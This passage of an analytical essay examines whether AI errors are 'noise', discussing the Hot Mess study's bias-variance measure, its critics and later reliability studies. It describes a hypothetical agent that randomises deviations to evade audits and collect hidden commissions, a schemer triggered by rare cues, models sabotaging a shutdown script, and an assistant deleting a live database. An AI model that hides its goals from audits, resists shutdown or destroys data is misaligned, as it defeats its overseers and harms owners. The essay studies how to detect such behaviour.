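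The softmax rule is one such assumption. Because it gives better options a higher probability, it rules out an agent that consistently chooses what it likes least. An observer who uses the rule to infer that the shopping agent wants to save money is therefore relying partly on this assumption, not only on the agent's choices.

Looking inside the agent may reduce how much the observer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour. Reading the program might reveal what she wants even though her call does not, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which the label alone doesn't establish.

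## What follows when an AI system's deviations are called noise

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires assumptions, but researchers can measure how consistent a system's errors are. Many people who worry about powerful AI picture a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. If a system's errors are noise, that worry seems misplaced, because a system that errs at random isn't working towards anything. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested how well the noise description fits real models. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

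### Splitting error into bias and variance

The study runs a model many times on the same question and checks whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. If the right answer is a number t and the model's answer X varies from run to run, then

E[(X − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X).

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the target. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

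We can apply this to the shopping agent by scoring a deviation as 1 and a choice that fits the goal as 0, with 0 as the target. If the agent deviates on a pair with probability p, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). An agent with p = 0.1 on every pair therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9. An agent with p = 0.99 on 100 of the pairs and 0.001 on the rest has an error-incoherence of about 0.02, although it deviates just as often overall.

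Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples for each question or task. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects)
- software repairs from SWE-Bench, which unit tests check automatically
- questions about a model's own attitudes, for example to being shut down.

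The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the same split. The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

The most consistent finding was that, in every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions might explain this, so the researchers also split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was much more incoherent. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

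Model size had no such consistent effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they were more incoherent. Errors on the hardest questions also became more incoherent with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

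Combining several answers, known as ensembling, reduced the incoherence. The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. They warn that ensembling is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo an action and try again.

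Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They would therefore put relatively more effort into preventing badly chosen training goals and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward it is trained on.

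### Critics and replies

Two critiques soon appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. The first, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English an incoherent agent is a confused one, but the study measures only the share of error that comes from variance. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent even though it almost never errs, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

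The critique also argues that error-incoherence tended to fall with model size rather than rise. For Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. According to the critique, none of the experiments supports predictions about superintelligent systems.

One of the researchers replied that some of these points were right, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researcher distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single transcript resemble one another, both of which people also call coherence. The team then revised its blog post to call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". The revised post also says that larger models don't reliably make more coherent errors.

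Another author defended the substance, arguing that the finding about length is extremely robust and that trends measured on existing models are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The rare failures of the nearly perfect model with high variance would at least not serve the same goal from one copy to the next. That is reassuring, though it depends on the variance meaning what it appears to mean.

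According to the second critique, longer reasoning does go with more incoherent errors, but this may not reveal anything about the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument can lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer samples would then produce more varied answers, whichever model generated them. This explanation fits the multiple-choice results well. It casts more doubt on the study's account of the models than on its forecast, because a correlation can still be used to predict how models will fail on long tasks.

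### Newer models

Later measurements conflict on whether newer and larger models are more consistent. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the original data and found that, for single-letter answers, the logarithmic measure counts nearly all of a model's error as variance if its most common answer is right, however rarely it errs. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

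For a whole set of questions, the score is roughly the number of samples that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A small model that always fails 50 of 100 questions and fails the other 50 a fifth of the time would score 10/60, or about 0.17. A larger model that always fails five questions and fails the other 95 one time in 20 would score 4.75/9.75, or about 0.49. The larger model would depart from its usual answer less than half as often, but its score would be almost three times as high.

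Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, such as how often two samples disagree. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The original finding therefore doesn't mean that larger models are less consistent. Both results can be true, because a model can become more consistent overall while scatter makes up a larger share of its remaining errors.

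The same team then asked 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, so that a contradiction would be hard to excuse. Another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions, and on average the chat models held the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Because it is hard to contradict oneself on such questions, this result doesn't show that the models are consistent on others.

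Agents on longer tasks look less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in a general assistance set and a customer service set. All of them often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

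Full success on every run is also rare in programming. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks, with five runs per task and partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 67.3 and 63.7 per cent, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit on all five runs. The models probably failed some of these tasks consistently rather than intermittently, since the researchers selected tasks that current models found hard.

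### Variance depends on what is averaged over

All these figures depend on what the researchers held fixed between samples. Suppose a model's outcome is +1 on half its runs and −1 on the other half, and the target is 0. The average outcome is 0, so the bias is 0, the variance is 1 and the error-incoherence is 1, its maximum. Suppose the researchers then discover that the prompt has two versions, and that the model always produces +1 for one and −1 for the other. Within each version, the variance is 0, the squared bias is 1 and the error-incoherence is 0, although the model's behaviour and total error have not changed.

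In general, if F is a feature that varies between samples,

E[(E[X|F] − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(E[X|F]).

The left side is the average squared bias for an observer who knows F. It exceeds the squared bias for an observer who doesn't by Var(E[X|F]), and the variance shrinks by the same amount. So with squared error, learning more about the samples can lower the error-incoherence but never raise it.

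Suppose the shop shows a best-seller badge on the more expensive product on a random tenth of visits, and the agent takes that product exactly when it sees the badge. Over many visits, each pair produces a deviation a tenth of the time, so the error-incoherence is 0.9, but for someone who recorded the badges it is 0. Conditional complexity expresses this dependence on side information in bits.

An observer who also knows the random seed can remove the sampling variance as well, but only if the hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly, which it often doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it, and attributed the remaining differences to causes such as rounding and how busy the server was.

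In the Hot Mess study, the prompts for GPQA and MMLU varied between samples. The usual method was to put solved examples before each question, using ten different sets and drawing three answers with each. The reported variance therefore includes any effect the choice of examples had on the answers. Some of that variance could be bias for an observer who knew which examples the model had seen.

This shows that the reported variance could hide a goal, but nothing in the study suggests that it does. The researchers picked the examples at random, and the examples most likely nudged a model whose answer was already uncertain. They also can't explain the results for SWE-Bench or the attitude questions, where the prompt stayed the same. For instance, when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample, although the researchers picked this case for its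 unusually high variance.

Researchers can measure how much of the variation depends on the prompt. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. They split the variation in the answers into a part that depended on the wording and a part that remained when the wording was fixed. Where the answers varied much, the second part was several times larger, so most of the variation did not come from these changes in wording, though some other feature of the prompt might still matter.

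Such a split also depends on the behaviour being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) had models generate ideas. The choice of model explained 51 per cent of the variance in the number of ideas, repeated sampling from the same model 34 per cent and the prompt 4 per cent. The prompt mattered much more for the quality of the ideas. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of a question from the effect of rewording it. It treats its figure for rewording as an upper limit because that figure includes some sampling noise.

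The choice of what to average over also affects a dispute about the study. Its first critic complained that it assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well until misbehaving serves a hidden aim. One author replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome. That is true if the evaluator holds fixed whatever the schemer reacts to. But if a schemer acted on a cue present in a tenth of the samples, nine-tenths of its error would be counted as variance, as with the agent that reacts to the badge.

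### From "no pattern found" to "safe to ignore"

Someone who calls an agent's deviations noise can easily move from "I found no pattern" to "there is no pattern," then to "chance produced the deviations," "no goal lies behind them," and finally "they are safe to ignore," but no claim in this sequence implies the next.

A search can miss a pattern, as with the agent that consults the digits of pi. A post titled *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a pattern in the Hot Mess results that nobody had looked for. Its author suspects that much of the variance on long tasks comes from models losing track of something they read early on. If so, repeating the information just before the decision should prevent many of the failures, and knowing how far back it appeared would help predict them. The post reports no results, so this is only a guess.

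An agent can produce a record without a pattern even if it doesn't act by chance. Suppose a developer rolls a ten-sided die 1,000 times and stores the results in a file, and the agent chooses the more expensive product wherever the file contains an 8. The residual will almost certainly have no short description, even though the only chance events were the die rolls, which happened before the agent made its first choice.

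Random behavior can also serve a goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player picks each move at random with probability one third, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. One commenter on the first LessWrong critique pointed out that such players would count as heavily incoherent under the error-incoherence measure, however well they played.

The shopping agent could have a similar reason to randomise. Suppose it secretly aims to collect commissions from the more expensive sellers, and its owner can audit any purchase for $1 and recover $10 if the purchase was a deviation. An audit is worthwhile only if the chance of a deviation is above 10 per cent. If the agent deviated on every tenth purchase, the owner could audit just those and, over 1,000 purchases, recover $1,000 for $100. If it instead deviates at random just under 10 per cent of the time, the owner has no reason to audit anything,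 and the agent keeps every commission. Its residual fits the noise model almost perfectly because a predictable pattern would make audits worthwhile.

The owner could still discover this goal from the rate of deviation, though not from where the deviations fall. If the price of an audit fell to 50 cents, an agent that knew this would have to cut its rate to just under 5 per cent, while a merely careless agent would keep deviating at the same rate.

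Chance can also determine which goal an agent pursues in a given run. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and others in which reasoning models were given a series of problems and told to allow themselves to be shut down. Many sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later found that the sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Graham and colleagues conclude that the prompt was ambiguous and that the models resolved the ambiguity differently in different samples. If so, a model may have sensibly followed one reading of its instructions in each run, even though the outcomes varied between runs.

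In other cases, the variation does reflect a lack of preference. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made models choose between saving people of different nationalities, and the choices varied. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it every time. The forced choices had probably varied because the model had to name somebody. From those choices alone, researchers could not have told whether the model was indifferent or the question was unclear.

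The last step, concluding that deviations are safe to ignore because no goal lies behind them, is the most dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The database's owner suffers the same loss whether or not the assistant had a motive. Rare accidents also become likely when an agent acts often enough. If each action carries an independent one in 10,000 chance of deleting something important, the chance of at least one such deletion in 100,000 actions is above 99.99 per cent.

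For this reason Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where 99 harmless runs could hide one disaster. They also say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, much like the shopping agent, may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. The original version of the Hot Mess blog post included the warning "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI", which the revised version leaves out.

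### Patterns without goals

The opposite inference, from a pattern to a goal, fails just as easily. Suppose a bug makes the shopping agent stop reading a price at the first comma, so it reads "1,299" as 1. It then buys the more expensive product whenever that product costs 1,000 or more and the other costs less than 1,000. If exactly 100 pairs fit this description, the residual has a very simple pattern, but the agent is still trying to save money.

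One way to tell a defect from a goal is to change something that affects only the defect. If the shop writes "1299" instead, the buggy agent will stop deviating, whereas an agent whose goal was to buy expensive products would keep buying them. A single test may not be conclusive, because an agent could have a habit that persists after the change.

Graham and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in a model that other researchers had trained on facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Those researchers had reported that the model adopts Hitler's persona. It does often give his identity when asked "Who are you?", but it is just as likely to do so when asked "Who am I?" The deviation from normal behaviour is regular, but it looks more like a tendency to bring up Hitler in any context than a persona with aims of its own.

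The same caution applies to bias in the Hot Mess study. The first LessWrong critique points out that the smallest networks in the imitation task had a large bias because they couldn't follow the correct path, not because they were heading toward a different target. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably doesn't have the goal of making that answer true.

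### A noise claim that somebody can refute

Whether an AI system's deviations count as noise depends on the description language, the side information, the available computing time and the noise model. Without these details, the statement "the deviations are noise" may only reflect the observer's situation. Once the observer specifies them, whether the deviations are noise is a matter of fact, just as a train's speed is once we say it is measured relative to the track.

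For the shopping agent, a complete claim might read:

The noise model gives equal probability to every record with 100 deviations in 1,000 choices, so the code length of this residual is 464 bits. No Python program of 444 bits or fewer prints the residual within 10¹³ processor steps, even with access to the prices and page positions of all the products.

The time allowance is roughly an hour on a laptop, and 444 bits leave room for 55 characters. Anyone can refute the claim by producing one such program, and everyone who runs it will get the same result. If the agent had the comma bug, and `p` were the list of price pairs with the cheaper price first, this line would be enough:

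`for a,b in p:print(+(a<1e3<=b),end='')`

It takes 312 bits, including the end-of-line character, which is 152 fewer than the noise model's code. If the noise model were correct, a saving that large would occur less than once in 10⁴⁵ records.

The time limit also makes the claim easier to check in principle than one about Kolmogorov complexity. We could stop each program after 10¹³ steps, so we wouldn't need to know whether it eventually halts. There are finitely many programs to try, so this procedure would settle whether the claim is true. Nobody could carry it out, though, because there are more than 10¹³³ strings of that length. In practice, the observer has to support the claim by listing the patterns they looked for, or by showing independently that the deviations come from a random source.

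The claim is deliberately narrow. It doesn't cover the supplier names, so finding a pattern in them wouldn't refute it. It also doesn't establish whether chance produced the deviations, whether a goal lies behind them or how much they cost. Addressing those questions requires other evidence, such as repeated runs with new seeds, tests that change the agent's incentives and a record of losses.

Such a claim can be objective and true but still useless, for example if the observer allows the program only one second and no side information. The conditions therefore have to suit the purpose. An evaluator who fears a hidden trigger can sensibly base them on the agent's own situation. The side information should include everything the agent saw, not just prices and positions, because an agent can react only to what reaches it and to its own random draws. The time limit should be at least as long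 as the agent took to choose.

Even then, an evaluator with a record of 1,000 choices can detect only triggers with short descriptions. If a trigger accounts for every deviation but takes 2,000 bits to describe, the evaluator would need about 4,300 choices before describing the trigger saved 20 bits.
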